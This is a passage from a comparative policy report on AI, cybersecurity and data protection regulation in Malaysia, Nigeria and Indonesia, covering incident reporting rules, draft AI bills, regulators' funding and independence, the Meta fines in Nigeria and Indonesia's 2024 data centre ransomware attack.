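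4. The sector lead sends the chief executive a report on the situation in its industry. It has no formal part in NACSA's investigation.
5. If the officer confirms the attack, the chief executive may order the company to take particular steps to recover and to prevent another one.
6. Within 14 days of its first notice, the company must add what it knows about the attackers, their methods, the number of machines affected and its own response.

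The best feature of this procedure is that the power company reports to the sector lead and NACSA at the same time, so neither has to rely on the other to pass the message on. The sector lead can quickly warn other power companies, and NACSA can see whether a bank reported the same method of attack that morning.

Punishment is slower because neither NACSA nor the sector lead can impose it. The Public Prosecutor must consent to a prosecution in writing, and a court must convict. If the company hid the attack for four days, the maximum penalty would be a fine of 500,000 ringgit (more than 100,000 US dollars), ten years in prison or both. According to the law firm Donovan & Ho, six offences can be settled without trial, including failing to carry out a risk assessment and failing to follow NACSA's directions. The settlement can be at most half the maximum fine, and the prosecutor must again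 agree.

These penalties seem badly balanced. The fine is trivial for a large power company, whereas Chile's maximum for the same failure by a critical operator is about 1.4 million dollars. But the prison term would frighten a compliance officer, whom the Act allows prosecutors to charge alongside the company. Prosecutors may hesitate to seek prison for a late form, which would leave NACSA with little to use against ordinary carelessness. The Energy Commission (2025), which regulates the peninsula's electricity industry, can separately put pressure on the company, whether or not it is the sector lead.

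### Results that outsiders cannot see

NACSA made rules quickly, with its chief executive issuing ten directives by late 2026 on subjects including incident reports, designation, risk assessments and audits. The seventh sets out how sector leads should prepare their codes, and NACSA supplies a template, which should make the codes more alike. The sixth extended the grace period for cybersecurity companies to obtain a licence, so at least one part of the scheme ran late.

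There is much less evidence on results. When the Act took effect, the chief executive, Megat Zuhairy Megat Tajuddin, said that an older directive covered 299 critical operators and that he expected the number to rise (New Straits Times, *Nacsa to revamp critical infrastructure list under new Cyber Security Act*, 2024). No later count has come to light, nor have any figures for codes endorsed, incidents handled or prosecutions.

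Part of this silence is deliberate. Megat Zuhairy said the list of operators would stay classified because publishing it would make them targets. The worry is reasonable, but secrecy prevents the kind of outside check that Mellafe made of Chile's published list. NACSA could publish totals for each sector without naming any company, which would show whether the leads are doing their jobs.

The Malaysian case is good evidence about legal design but weak evidence about performance. The arrangement also had not been tested by a change of prime minister when the AI proposals appeared, because Anwar Ibrahim, who signed the incident regulations as prime minister in 2024, was still in office.

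### The National AI Office and the company that replaced it

The cabinet approved a National AI Office (NAIO) on 28 August 2024, two days after the Cyber Security Act took effect. NAIO had no statute of its own and a much weaker legal position than NACSA. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* describes it as a strategic initiative under the digital ministry, which housed it inside MyDigital Corporation while it developed. BABL AI's *Malaysia Establishes National AI Office to Drive Regional Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* puts its 2025 funding at 10 million ringgit. No staff figure has been found.

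In July 2026 the government moved NAIO's functions to AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent corporation under the same ministry, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. The government can run training or test models through a limited company ("Berhad"), but the company needs a statute to compel a bank to hand over records.

According to its *FAQ*, AI Malaysia is responsible for driving AI implementation, coordination and the growth of the industry. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, is also building an AI safety institute inside the company. If the company becomes the regulator too, its managers will have to promote AI systems, test them and punish their makers. Malaysia avoided most of this conflict in cybersecurity because NACSA is not judged on computer sales.

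### What the AI Governance Bill would require

On 10 July 2026 NAIO opened a three-week public consultation on an AI Governance Bill. Until then, the main national rules on AI had been voluntary guidelines that the science ministry published in September 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the Bill would cover developers, who shape what a system can do, and deployers, who put it to use. A hospital that adapts a foreign model could be both. The Bill would apply to any AI system used in Malaysia, wherever its servers are, except for personal use and systems that serve only national defence or security.

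A central AI authority would oversee safety, including testing and incident reports. It would investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risk. It would also help organisations adopt AI responsibly through training and sandboxes, which are supervised trials with lighter rules. The published summaries do not identify an existing body as the authority. AI Malaysia is the obvious candidate because it inherited NAIO's work, but the government could create a separate regulator.

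Developers and deployers would have to pay "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and security, and responsible use of data. Their other duties would depend on the risk. The proposal counts four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a constitutional liberty, and a breach of any written law. It sorts systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1, unacceptable risk: someone builds or uses the system with the intention of causing harm. The Bill would ban this.
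- Tier 2, high risk: nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, lists the duties as risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation.
- Tier 3, low risk: there is no foreseeable material harm. Only the baseline duties apply.

Intention is a poor basis for the top tier. A company could release a model that is very good at breaking into power networks while hoping nobody uses it that way. The model would fall into Tier 2, and the Bill would allow it as long as the company met its duties. The phrase "any written law" could also cover trivial systems, because almost any software can lead someone to break some rule.

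In the surname example, a doctor who reads another patient's allergy list creates a risk of bodily injury, so the hospital's system is clearly high risk. The bank's refusal to lend to good borrowers would count as a harm only if it broke a law. The same fault in the same model could therefore bring strict duties for the hospital and light ones for the bank.

### How closely the Bill follows the 2024 Act

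The sector leads reappear in the AI proposal, but with a different relationship to the centre.

| Feature | Cyber Security Act 2024 | AI proposal of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central body | Chief executive of NACSA, in the Prime Minister's Department | A new authority, whose place in government is open |
| Who appoints sector leads | The prime minister, on the chief executive's recommendation | The authority itself |
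| Leads' powers | The Act fixes them, and they apply on appointment | The authority delegates them where a lead has the legal power, expertise and capacity |
| Who must comply | Operators that a lead has designated, in eleven sectors | Developers and deployers in general, with exemptions |
| What counts as an incident | An unauthorised act that harms the security of a computer system | A failure, misuse, unexpected effect or near miss that causes or could cause harm |
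| Where reports go | To NACSA and the sector lead at once | To the authority, with links to comparable sector channels |

The Bill's biggest advance is its wider definition of an incident. Under the 2024 Act, an incident requires someone to act "without lawful authority". In the surname example, the developer was entitled to update its own model, so neither the bank nor the hospital would have had to report anything to NACSA. The Bill would cover both cases, as well as near misses, such as a nurse spotting the wrong name in time.

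The reporting route is a step backwards. Rahmat Lim & Partners explain that the authority would build a repository of incidents but integrate with the reporting systems that sector leads already have. Evidence that incidents share a cause could then stay split between regulators unless each forwards its reports in a form the authority can compare. The power company's double report avoids that risk and only requires adding one addressee to a form.

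The proposal also seems to lack a counterpart to the prime minister's committee, since neither law firm's summary mentions one. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports that in October 2026 Gobind described the digital ministry as the leader that brings all the ministries together. The usual weakness of this coordinating-ministry model is that the digital ministry would have to persuade its equals. In cybersecurity, by contrast, it is one of three leads for a single sector and takes directions from a committee under the prime minister.

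### Would sector leads write inconsistent rules?

The consultancy Access Partnership warned in *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) that relying on sector leads could produce inconsistent obligations across industries. A developer that sells one model to a bank and a hospital might have to retest every update for the central bank but only review the model once a year for the health ministry. NAIO had already acknowledged a version of this problem in its consultation paper, which referred to "differing standards and approaches" building up across sectors without a common law (quoted in CyberPeace, *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*).

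Gobind set out the government's position in June, before the consultation opened. Regulators such as Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, would keep supervising their own industries while NAIO set broader guardrails, as The Sun's *Coordinated approach to AI governance* (2026) reports. He was launching a study by the consultancy Accenture and FIDE Forum, a financial industry group. The study found that 71% of Malaysian banks had implemented at least one AI application. The central bank therefore already has AI systems to supervise, and its examiners know how to recognise a wrongful loan refusal.

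This is a good reason to let sectors enforce the rules, but a weaker reason to let them define an incident or set the minimum level of testing, since a bank examiner has no special knowledge of how to find dangerous behaviour in a model. The 2024 Act separates these roles well, because sector leads write the codes but the chief executive can refuse any code below the national minimum. The law firms' summaries describe sector guidelines and codes under the AI Bill but mention no similar veto. Without one, the authority would have no obvious way to stop sector codes from diverging, and the objection would be largely right.

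The expertise argument also applies only where an AI product belongs to a sector. Gobind told parliament in November that the government was studying AI companions and chatbots that could make children emotionally dependent on them, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). Neither bank examiners nor hospital inspectors oversee children's use of chatbots. Gobind planned to coordinate with the health ministry on mental health and with the women's and family ministry on social protection. The digital ministry also wants developers of children's chatbots to carry out regular risk assessments and filter harmful content, as The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026) reports. The central authority would need its own inspectors to check that these developers do so.

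Foreign developers are another difficulty. The Bill's reach is broad on paper, but Malaysian officials may have little leverage over a company with no presence in the country. For this reason, the law firm Edwin Lee & Partners called for an international cooperation mechanism in its submission, according to CyberPeace. Sector leads can help a little. A central bank cannot easily fine a foreign developer, but it can tell the banks it supervises to stop buying the product.

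### A Bill that keeps slipping

In November 2025 Gobind said that the Bill was in the final phase of drafting, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent*. In July 2026 NAIO was still asking the public how to define AI. Access Partnership then expected the Bill to reach parliament in November or December 2026. By September Gobind was allowing for a delay until the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In late October he told parliament that officials were still drafting the Bill.

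On 24 November 2026 he promised that the Bill would introduce incident reporting, crisis protocols and compulsory response mechanisms for high-risk uses, all working through existing sector channels to avoid overlap. Until parliament passes the Bill, Malaysia's binding rules on AI still come from its general laws and its sector regulators.

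## Nigeria: a technology agency as lead regulator

A bill in Nigeria's National Assembly would make the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) the lead regulator for AI and much else in the digital economy, although NITDA exists to develop the industry it would regulate. Malaysia may do much the same on a smaller scale by putting a company whose job is to spread AI in charge of its AI rules. Nigeria has already abandoned a version of this arrangement for data protection, which NITDA oversaw until lawmakers gave the job to a separate commission in 2023.

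### How data protection left NITDA

NITDA issued the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation in 2019 because the country had no general privacy statute. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) describes the regulation as closer to a guideline than a law. It rested on the agency's existing mandate rather than an act of parliament, and powerful companies disputed that it was binding on them.

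The government took several attempts to replace it. It finished a data protection bill in 2020, dropped it, and by November 2021 was looking for a consultant to help write another, according to IAPP's *Nigeria seeks consultant for new data protection bill draft* (2021). In 2022 it moved the work to the Nigeria Data Protection Bureau, which still had no statute. President Bola Tinubu signed the Nigeria Data Protection Act on 12 June 2023, and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) took over from the bureau.

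Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* says the Act was passed to fill gaps in the 2019 regulation, give the existing data protection body a legal foundation, and meet a condition for rolling out a national digital identity programme. None of these reasons is an objection to one agency both promoting and policing technology. Lawmakers could have solved the legal problem by giving NITDA a privacy statute, so separating data protection from NITDA is weak evidence that Nigeria rejected the dual role on principle.

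When data protection passed from NITDA to the NDPC, the Act kept NITDA's rules in force as if the NDPC had issued them, so companies had rules to follow while the commission wrote its own.

### An independent commission without a budget

The NDPC can fine organisations it classes as being of major importance up to 10 million naira (about 7,000 dollars) or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. Kenya's law applies the lower of two such figures, and Juma and Faturoti expect the Nigerian version to deter large companies better.

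There are reasons to doubt the independence of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission. It must follow the minister's directives, and its commissioner is subordinate to a Governing Council. The Act also makes it rely partly on other regulators for money. Its start-up grant was to come from the government's main account, the telecoms regulator and NITDA, the agency it had just left.

In July 2024, more than a year after the Act took effect, the privacy lawyer Olumide Babalola sued to make the government set up the commission's fund and release the grant. TheNigeriaLawyer reported that Babalola had suffered breaches of his privacy and argued that the NDPC had too little money to investigate them. He also had a financial interest, since he had worked as a consultant to the commission and claimed lost fees. No judgment has come to light. Leadership's *Firm sues NIMC, others on digital rights breach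 allegations* reported that the campaigner Gbenga Sesan also complained of underfunding, putting the commission's 2024 budget at zero naira.

No public source found so far lists the NDPC's staff numbers, but Juma and Faturoti found that it lacked expertise as well as funds. They put Nigeria's data protection fines in 2023 at more than 350 million naira, roughly a quarter of a million dollars at late-2025 rates. The commission also dealt with more than 400 reports of privacy breaches by lending apps. In one case, after a borrower fell behind on his payments, the lender accessed his phone and sent out confidential information to humiliate him. The commission called the firm to a meeting, where the firm denied being a lender and said the phone numbers were not its own.

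The commission must announce a decision within 45 days of such a meeting, but its guidance doesn't limit how long a complainant may wait for the meeting. An open-ended wait would be a serious flaw in AI oversight, because a faulty model can keep harming people in the meantime.

By 2026 many more organisations were complying. Vincent Olatunji, the head of the NDPC, counted 41,000 audit filings and registrations that year, up from 630 in the commission's first year, but said this was less than 5% of what he expected (EconoTimes, *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*, 2026, summarising his interview with another newspaper). This implies that he expected more than 820,000, but he did not explain how the commission had arrived at that number.

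In November 2024 the Federal High Court also limited the commission by striking down parts of its notice on which organisations must register (Izuogu 2025, *Fiduciary Duty and Data Protection*). Compliance within government is another weak point. In August 2026 the federal government was still directing its ministries and agencies to obey the 2023 Act (Nnamani 2026, *FG steps up data privacy enforcement in MDAs*).

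### Two regulators fine Meta

The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission and the NDPC tested Nigeria's concurrent jurisdiction when both acted against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over how it handled Nigerians' data.

| | Competition commission | NDPC |
|---|---|---|
| Order | July 2024 | 18 February 2025 |
| Fine | 220 million dollars | 32.8 million dollars, with eight corrective orders |
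| Main complaints | Collecting data without proper consent, exploitative privacy settings, treating Nigerians differently from users elsewhere | Unauthorised behavioural advertising, unlawful transfers of data abroad |
| Where Meta fought it | A competition tribunal | The Federal High Court in Abuja |
| Result | The tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and Meta said it would appeal | A settlement cancelled the fine on 3 November 2025 |

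The competition commission coordinated with the NDPC on its case, yet the NDPC issued separate orders seven months later. In March 2025 Meta asked the Federal High Court to declare the NDPC's whole process invalid. The judge refused to halt the NDPC's proceedings and ordered an accelerated hearing, according to Lawyard's *NDPC Urges Court to Strike out Meta’s Suit*. In July the NDPC was still asking the court to dismiss the suit (Akintaro, 2025, *NDPC urges Court to dismiss Meta’s suit*). The two sides then settled, and Justice J.K. Omotosho approved the terms.

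The Data Privacy Lawyers Association of Nigeria sued on 16 December 2025 to reopen the settlement. According to DNL Legal and Style's *DPLAN Sues Meta, NDPC Over $32.8m Consent Judgment*, the association argues that the fine was public revenue that the NDPC had no power to give up, and that the settlement also cancelled the corrective orders. It alleges collusion and says nobody consulted the more than 60 million Nigerians affected. Its lead counsel, Babalola, had earlier sued to get the commission its money.

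In return, Meta agreed to support a two-year programme of public data protection work, which the NDPC launched in June 2026. AllAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) lists training for data protection officers, research, and awareness campaigns for vulnerable groups, and says some of the work is expected to cover AI policy. The NDPC insists that the settlement does not limit its powers. Even so, the NDPC has a history of financial difficulties and now relies on a company it had recently tried to fine to support the programme.

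The public record does not show why the parties settled. The NDPC may have feared that the court would find fault with its procedure, which would have weakened its later cases, or it may have lacked the money for a long lawsuit. The lawyers' group suspects that the parties settled because the court might have upheld the sanctions.

Concurrent jurisdiction had mixed results. The competition commission's fine survived after the NDPC gave up its own, so the overlap worked as insurance, the benefit that Freeman and Rossi identified in shared power. But it produced no common rule. The two commissions relied on different laws, defended their orders in different places and ended with opposite results. A third authority, the advertising regulator, had separately sued Meta for 30 billion naira (Templars, *Recent Regulatory Enforcement Updates in Nigeria*, 2024). Chile's rule against double penalties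 avoids part of this problem.

### What the bill would let NITDA do

The communications ministry, which oversees NITDA, proposed the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill in 2024. Much of it concerns electronic signatures, online contracts and paperless government. For AI, it would turn NITDA, which now has a few useful controls, into a regulator with wide powers.

NITDA already has some say over AI in the public sector. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, report that since February 2025 federal bodies have needed its approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more. It also houses the National Centre for AI and Robotics, which does research and training. Adaramola, in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, sets out what the bill would add. NITDA could:

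- audit companies and public institutions, and accredit private AI auditors;
- order an organisation to correct a fault;
- suspend an AI system that poses an imminent risk;
- impose fines of up to 10 million naira or 2% of the previous year's gross revenue in Nigeria;
- run a sandbox for new products.

The power to suspend would matter most in the surname example, because NITDA could stop all three users from running the faulty model with one decision. The fine is weaker, since a foreign developer may earn very little in Nigeria.

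Accounts differ on whether the bill sets risk classes. Adaramola found none. Instead, NITDA would write rules that take account of a system's purpose, the severity and reversibility of its harms, its autonomy, and whether a person can intervene. But Senator Shuaib Salisu, who sponsors the bill and chairs the Senate committee on it, said in July 2026 that it sorts AI into "about four or five" categories with different requirements (quoted in THISDAY, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, 2026). IT Edge News.Africa describes compulsory registration and licensing for high-risk uses, including finance, public administration and surveillance, along with independent annual audits. Salisu has amended the bill more than once, so these accounts may describe different drafts.

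If the statute defines which classes of AI system need a licence, the Assembly would have to reopen the law whenever a new kind of system appeared. Letting NITDA define them would be faster, but an agency that promotes Nigerian AI companies would then also decide which of them need a licence.

### When NITDA and another regulator disagree

Section 62 of the bill provides that it "shall prevail" over other laws on digital economy matters, according to TechCabal's *NITDA emerges as Nigeria's digital super-regulator under new bill*. The telecoms commission, the central bank, the securities commission and the NDPC would have concurrent jurisdiction with NITDA, whose rules would take precedence only where they concern digital transformation or governance. The clause leaves room for dispute over cases such as a bank's lending model, which is both a digital system and a banking product.

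The bill is also hard to reconcile with the Data Protection Act, which overrides earlier provisions that conflict with it. Courts often prefer the later of two conflicting laws, so the bill could return to NITDA some of the authority it lost in 2023 without abolishing the NDPC.

In October 2024, lawyers consulted for Nairametrics' *Lawyers fault N10 million fine provision* (2024) expected NITDA to clash with other agencies. A year later, in ITREALMS's *Udotai slams Digital Economy Bill* (2025), another critic warned that section 62 would cause turf battles with the central bank, the telecoms commission and the NDPC.

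Unlike Chile's law, the bill provides a way to resolve such disputes. Those the agencies cannot settle would go to the Attorney General, who is also the justice minister, which would put Nigeria on the arbitration step of Metcalfe's scale. But the arbiter is a member of the government, and according to TechCabal, NITDA makes the referral even though it is one of the parties. If the NDPC wanted to stop a ministry from using an AI system that NITDA had approved, a minister would decide the dispute. This process suits disagreements over technical standards, but it is a poor way to handle an independent regulator's objections.

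The bill also provides for a Multistakeholder Coordination Group, meant to shorten approval times for start-ups. IT Edge News.Africa names the telecoms commission, the central bank, the NDPC and the Office of the National Security Adviser among the bodies whose rules the bill would harmonise with NITDA's. Faster approvals would help small companies that now go to several offices to get one product approved. The group would be more useful for safety if its members also pooled incident reports, which its published purpose does not include.

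While the bill waits, the sector regulators have written their own AI rules. In June 2025 the central bank adopted standards that require independent annual checks of the AI models that financial institutions use against money laundering. The telecoms commission's new code, which was due to start in August 2026, requires internet providers to notify the commission before they deploy AI that affects network management or customers. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to let the central bank supervise large financial technology companies more closely, allAfrica reported. NITDA would therefore be claiming precedence over regulators that already have AI rules.

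### A rival commission, and two bills still waiting

The National AI Commission (Establishment) Bill, introduced in the Senate in February 2025, would create a standalone AI regulator instead of adding to NITDA's powers. A House of Representatives bill from October 2024 would set up a National AI Regulatory Authority, so lawmakers have at least three candidates for the job, including NITDA. Published accounts of the Senate bill give little detail about the commission's funding, its powers or how it would work with NITDA.

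Neither the digital economy bill nor the commission bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said at a public hearing on 10 November 2025 that he expected the president to sign the digital economy bill that week. In July 2026 Salisu said the bill was in its third reading and would pass within weeks. Buza and Taha, whose review also runs to July 2026, record only its first reading, in July 2024. Nigeria holds elections in 2027, and an AI bill from 2021 failed because it did not complete its legislative cycle.

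### Should one agency promote AI and police it?

Supporters of NITDA can point to the NDPC, which lawmakers created as an independent body with strong powers on paper. Within about a year, a lawyer was in court trying to get it funded. A new AI commission could have the same trouble, whereas NITDA is already operating, with a research centre and a role in government purchasing. Nigeria also has about nine bodies that regulate some part of the digital economy, by TechCabal's count, and a telecoms executive told the outlet that the country should merge those that do similar work.

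An agency that promotes technology companies also learns things that an inspector may not. Start-ups have a reason to show it their products because it can help them, and a sandbox would let NITDA see a risky system before release. Inspectors who know companies only through complaints are more likely to ban useful products or miss dangerous ones.

The objection to NITDA as lead regulator is that its success depends on more people using AI. Its roadmap aims for 80% of its staff to adopt AI tools. If it suspended a product from its own sandbox, it would be admitting that it had misjudged the product, and the company's founders would complain at once. People harmed by a bad loan decision, however, may never learn that a model made it. NITDA could therefore act late even without corruption.

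The problem is worse when the state uses AI. NITDA approves the purchase, supervises the computer units that the bill would require in every ministry, and would then audit the system. In the surname example, NITDA's own staff would audit a tax office model whose purchase NITDA had approved.

The Association of Licensed Telecommunications Operators has asked lawmakers to leave policy to NITDA and technical regulation to sector regulators. Its chairman argued that mixing the two could deter investment, according to Nairametrics' *National Digital Economy Bill may cause regulatory overlap in ICT sector* (2025). The association's members probably prefer a regulator they know, but their argument does not depend on that preference.

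Separation has not stopped the NDPC from promoting an industry either. In November 2026 it announced that data protection work had created more than 27,000 jobs in under three years, and it set a target of about 500,000 (Ogundapo, 2026, *Nigeria created over 27,000 jobs in data compliance sector*). Its incentive differs from NITDA's, because strict rules create more compliance jobs. A regulator that judges its success by those jobs may demand too many audits and registrations, but it has less reason to go easy on an offender.

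The conflict of interest is therefore most serious for the bill's powers to classify systems by risk, suspend them and fine their makers. NITDA could run the sandbox, test models and train specialists without much harm, while the NDPC and the sector regulators handled enforcement. Since September 2025, the NDPC's rules have required organisations that use AI on personal data to test it in low-risk settings, monitor it, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. These rules would cover all three users in the surname example, but the NDPC could enforce them only with a secure budget and enough technical staff.

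## Indonesia: a ministry in charge while the regulator waits

Unlike Nigeria, which created a data protection commission but was slow to fund it, Indonesia still has no commission four years after passing its data protection law in 2022. In the meantime, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi, known as Kominfo until October 2024) does what it can of the regulator's work, but as a coordinating ministry it lacks the regulator's powers. It is also preparing the country's first general rules on AI, which would rely on penalties in the data protection law and an older law on electronic transactions.

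Law 27 of 2022 took effect on 17 October 2022. Article 58 assigns its implementation to an agency that the president designates and that answers to the president, and it leaves the details to a presidential regulation. Article 60 gives the agency fifteen powers, including inspecting computer systems and premises, demanding documents from companies and public bodies, issuing corrective orders, imposing sanctions, and judging whether a foreign country protects data well enough to receive it. Article 61 leaves the procedures for using these powers to a separate government regulation.

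Neither Article 58 nor Article 61 sets a date for creating the agency. *Government moving at snail's pace in forming data protection body* (Loasana, 2024) treated October 2024 as the government's deadline. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, describes the two years to October 2024 as a transition period for organisations that handle data. On either reading, companies had to comply with the law from October 2024, although it had no enforcer.

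### The path of the presidential regulation

Komdigi has described the early steps to parliament, and ANTARA (2026), the state news agency, reported them. Later reports fill in the rest.

| Step | Who acted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The communications ministry | Late 2022 to 2024 |
| Permission to proceed | The president, at the request of the administrative reform ministry | 4 March 2025 |
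| Talks between ministries | A committee under the administrative reform ministry | March to September 2025 |
| Harmonisation, a check against other laws | The law ministry | From October 2025 into 2026 |
| Publication of the draft | The government | End of February 2026 |
| Submission to the president | The administrative reform minister, by letter | 20 May 2026 |
| Signature | The president | None reported by early December 2026 |

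The deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said on 21 July 2026 that the regulation would be ready in about two months. On 4 November a Komdigi director, Muchtarul Huda, said only that the draft was final and with the president, as Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reports. The ministry had also prepared a task force to monitor data incidents while it hands its duties to the new agency.

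PPC Land attributes years of delay to the question of where the agency should sit, but the dates fit that explanation only loosely. More than 28 months passed between the law taking effect and the president permitting formal talks between ministries, and the talks then took about six months. Ministries may have argued informally before the talks began, or two successive governments may have had other priorities. Nothing in the public record shows that Komdigi stalled, although it stands to lose staff and duties. The decision has been the president's since May 2026.

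Indonesian lawmakers could have avoided some of this by creating the agency in the statute itself and fixing a start date, as Chile's did.

### Petitions to the Constitutional Court

In April 2026 a legal consultant, two advocates and a student asked the Constitutional Court to set a two-year deadline for the government to create the agency and issue the procedures. The advocates argued that they had no administrative body to take a client's complaint to. They also cited as precedent the court's earlier order to create, within two years, an independent body to supervise merit in the civil service.

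The Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) did not rule on the merits. In *Putusan Nomor 153/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026), issued on 17 June, the nine judges held that the petitioners' requests contradicted one another. One request asked the court to reinterpret both Article 58(5) and Article 61 but supplied new wording only for Article 58(5), and the next dealt with Article 61 again. The judges found the petition unclear and declined to consider it. A better-drafted petition might succeed, but its value would be limited because a two-year deadline from June 2026 would have expired in June 2028, long after the ministry's own target.

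Other challenges have followed. Five citizens contested Article 58(2) over the missing agency, and the court held a first hearing on 25 June, according to its press release, *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi Diuji ke MK* (2026). Another petition against the law, number 236, was still pending in July. According to an account cited by PPC Land, a Komdigi official told the court in that case about the letter of 20 May.

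On the content of the law, the court has mostly sided with the government. AHP's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates* (2026), a client note from an Indonesian law firm, covers three challenges filed in 2025, all of which failed:

- One concerned transfers of data abroad. The court held that judging other countries' standards is a matter for the executive.
- Another sought exceptions to the crime of unlawful disclosure for journalists, academics and artists. The court found that existing laws already protect them. It gave this ruling on 19 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Constitutional Court ruled to uphold existing legal framework without requested modifications* (2026) records.
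- The last would have made consent valid only with a certified electronic signature. The court called this unreasonable and left such details to implementing rules.

An earlier ruling, also from 2025, did change the law's effect by requiring an organisation to appoint a data protection officer if it meets any one of the statutory conditions. Some had read the law as requiring this only when all the conditions were met. But the rulings on transfers and consent leave the next decision to the executive, and the law assigns much of that work to an agency that does not exist.

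### Penalties that nobody can impose

Law 27 of 2022 allows written warnings, temporary bans on processing data, orders to delete it, and fines of up to 2% of annual revenue (Untari, 2026, *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan*). Only the agency can impose these sanctions. For AI, the temporary ban may be the greatest loss, because an authority could use it to stop a bank from running a faulty lending model while engineers look for the error.

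Komdigi has filled part of the gap. It checks whether registered apps and websites comply with the law, takes reports from the public, looks every day for illegal sales of personal data and gives advice. These services are useful, but they concentrate on what the ministry can see from outside. It would probably not find out that a hospital was mixing up patients' records on its internal network unless somebody complained.

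The police and courts do more. AHP counted at least 23 criminal cases, seven civil cases and six Constitutional Court decisions involving the law. Three notable criminal cases from 2025 involved using other people's identities to open Telegram accounts and sell one-time passwords, breaking into government systems to sell employees' data, and using stolen details to revive a dormant account. The courts convicted in all three, although in two they relied mainly on the older electronic transactions law.

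All three defendants had deliberately misused data. It is far easier to prosecute a thief than a company whose poor security let the thief in, but such companies are the usual targets of a data protection authority. Victims of careless or intrusive companies can sue. In January 2026 three former contract workers sued a company in the West Jakarta District Court for checking their credit histories without consent. They must pay for their own lawyers and find their own evidence, whereas the agency could have demanded the company's records.

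The government has meanwhile finished the other half of the legal framework by enacting Government Regulation 33 of 2026 on 16 July, less than a month after the court turned away the petition that had asked for it. The regulation has 225 articles and sets out how to investigate complaints and calculate fines. Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates* (2026), from a network of law firms, notes that copies had been circulating among lawyers since late August, although the government had neither announced the regulation nor posted it on the State Secretariat's website.

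From 16 January 2027, organisations that break the regulation will be liable to sanctions, but if the president has not signed by then, nobody will be able to issue the fines. Several other provisions also depend on the agency, which must list the countries that protect data adequately, write standard contracts for transfers abroad, approve companies' internal transfer rules, and publish the method for assessing risky processing.

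Government Regulation 33 already covers some uses of AI. It requires organisations to assess the risks to people before processing their data with new technology, and its official explanation gives AI as an example. The hospital, the bank and the tax office in the surname example would have to write such an assessment and update it when the risks changed. Once the agency is set up, they could also consult it about high-risk uses.

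The regulation gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach after establishing it with certainty. This spares companies from reporting false alarms, but it also allows a hospital that investigates for three weeks to wait that long before reporting. Chile's much shorter deadline starts as soon as an institution learns of an incident.

### The attack on the national data centre

A ransomware attack in June 2024 severely tested Indonesia's divided responsibilities. On 20 June a group calling itself Brain Cipher locked the files in a government data centre in Surabaya. Kominfo ran the centre to host government systems temporarily, using contractors that included a subsidiary of state-owned Telkom. The attack affected more than 230 ministries, agencies and local governments that used the centre. Immigration systems failed, and passengers queued at the main airports. The government refused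 to pay the 8 million dollars the attackers demanded.

A week later the National Cyber and Crypto Agency (BSSN), which sets security standards for government systems and helps investigate attacks, gave evidence to parliament. Its head, Hinsa Siburian, said that 98% of the data at the Surabaya centre had no backup. The communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, said that backup capacity had been available but optional, and that agencies had not used it because their budgets were tight. Meutya Hafid, who chaired the parliamentary commission, called the lack of backups stupidity. She became Komdigi's minister that October.

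Each institution could blame another. Kominfo ran the machines, the customers owned the data, and BSSN knew what good security required. BSSN's authority came from a presidential regulation, and it could not fine Kominfo or make a ministry buy a backup. An agency with the same powers as Chile's could have ordered the backups, and would have taken the blame if it had not.

On 1 July the coordinating minister for political, legal and security affairs, Hadi Tjahjanto, announced that backups would become compulsory and that BSSN would monitor the data centres more closely. Kominfo remained the operator. A minister senior enough to arbitrate had stepped in, but only eleven days after the attack, once it had become a national embarrassment. The attackers released the decryption key free of charge on 3 July, and the Kominfo director general responsible for the centre announced his resignation the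 next day.

The data centre failed for all its users at once, as a shared AI model would. Each of the 230 institutions had saved some money through its decision about backups, and apparently nobody was responsible for assessing the combined risk. An AI authority would need to know how many public offices depend on the same foreign model and have the power to require a fallback.

Had the data agency existed, it could also have summoned Kominfo's officials, inspected the centre and published its findings. Instead, the ministry that had run the centre itself oversaw data protection.

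### Independence as drafted

The draft regulation would make the data protection authority a non-ministerial government agency. The president would appoint its head, and three deputies would handle policy and guidance, dispute resolution, and compliance and enforcement. The agency would report to the president through Komdigi.

Officials have described this reporting line differently. In February 2026 Komdigi's secretary general, Ismail, told parliament that the agency would report directly to the president. In July Nezar said that it would work independently, and *Pemerintah Siapkan Lembaga Independen Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2026) reported his assurance that it would not sit under Komdigi. But he also said that its reports would reach the president through the ministry. AHP reads the draft as making Komdigi a channel with no say in the agency's operations.

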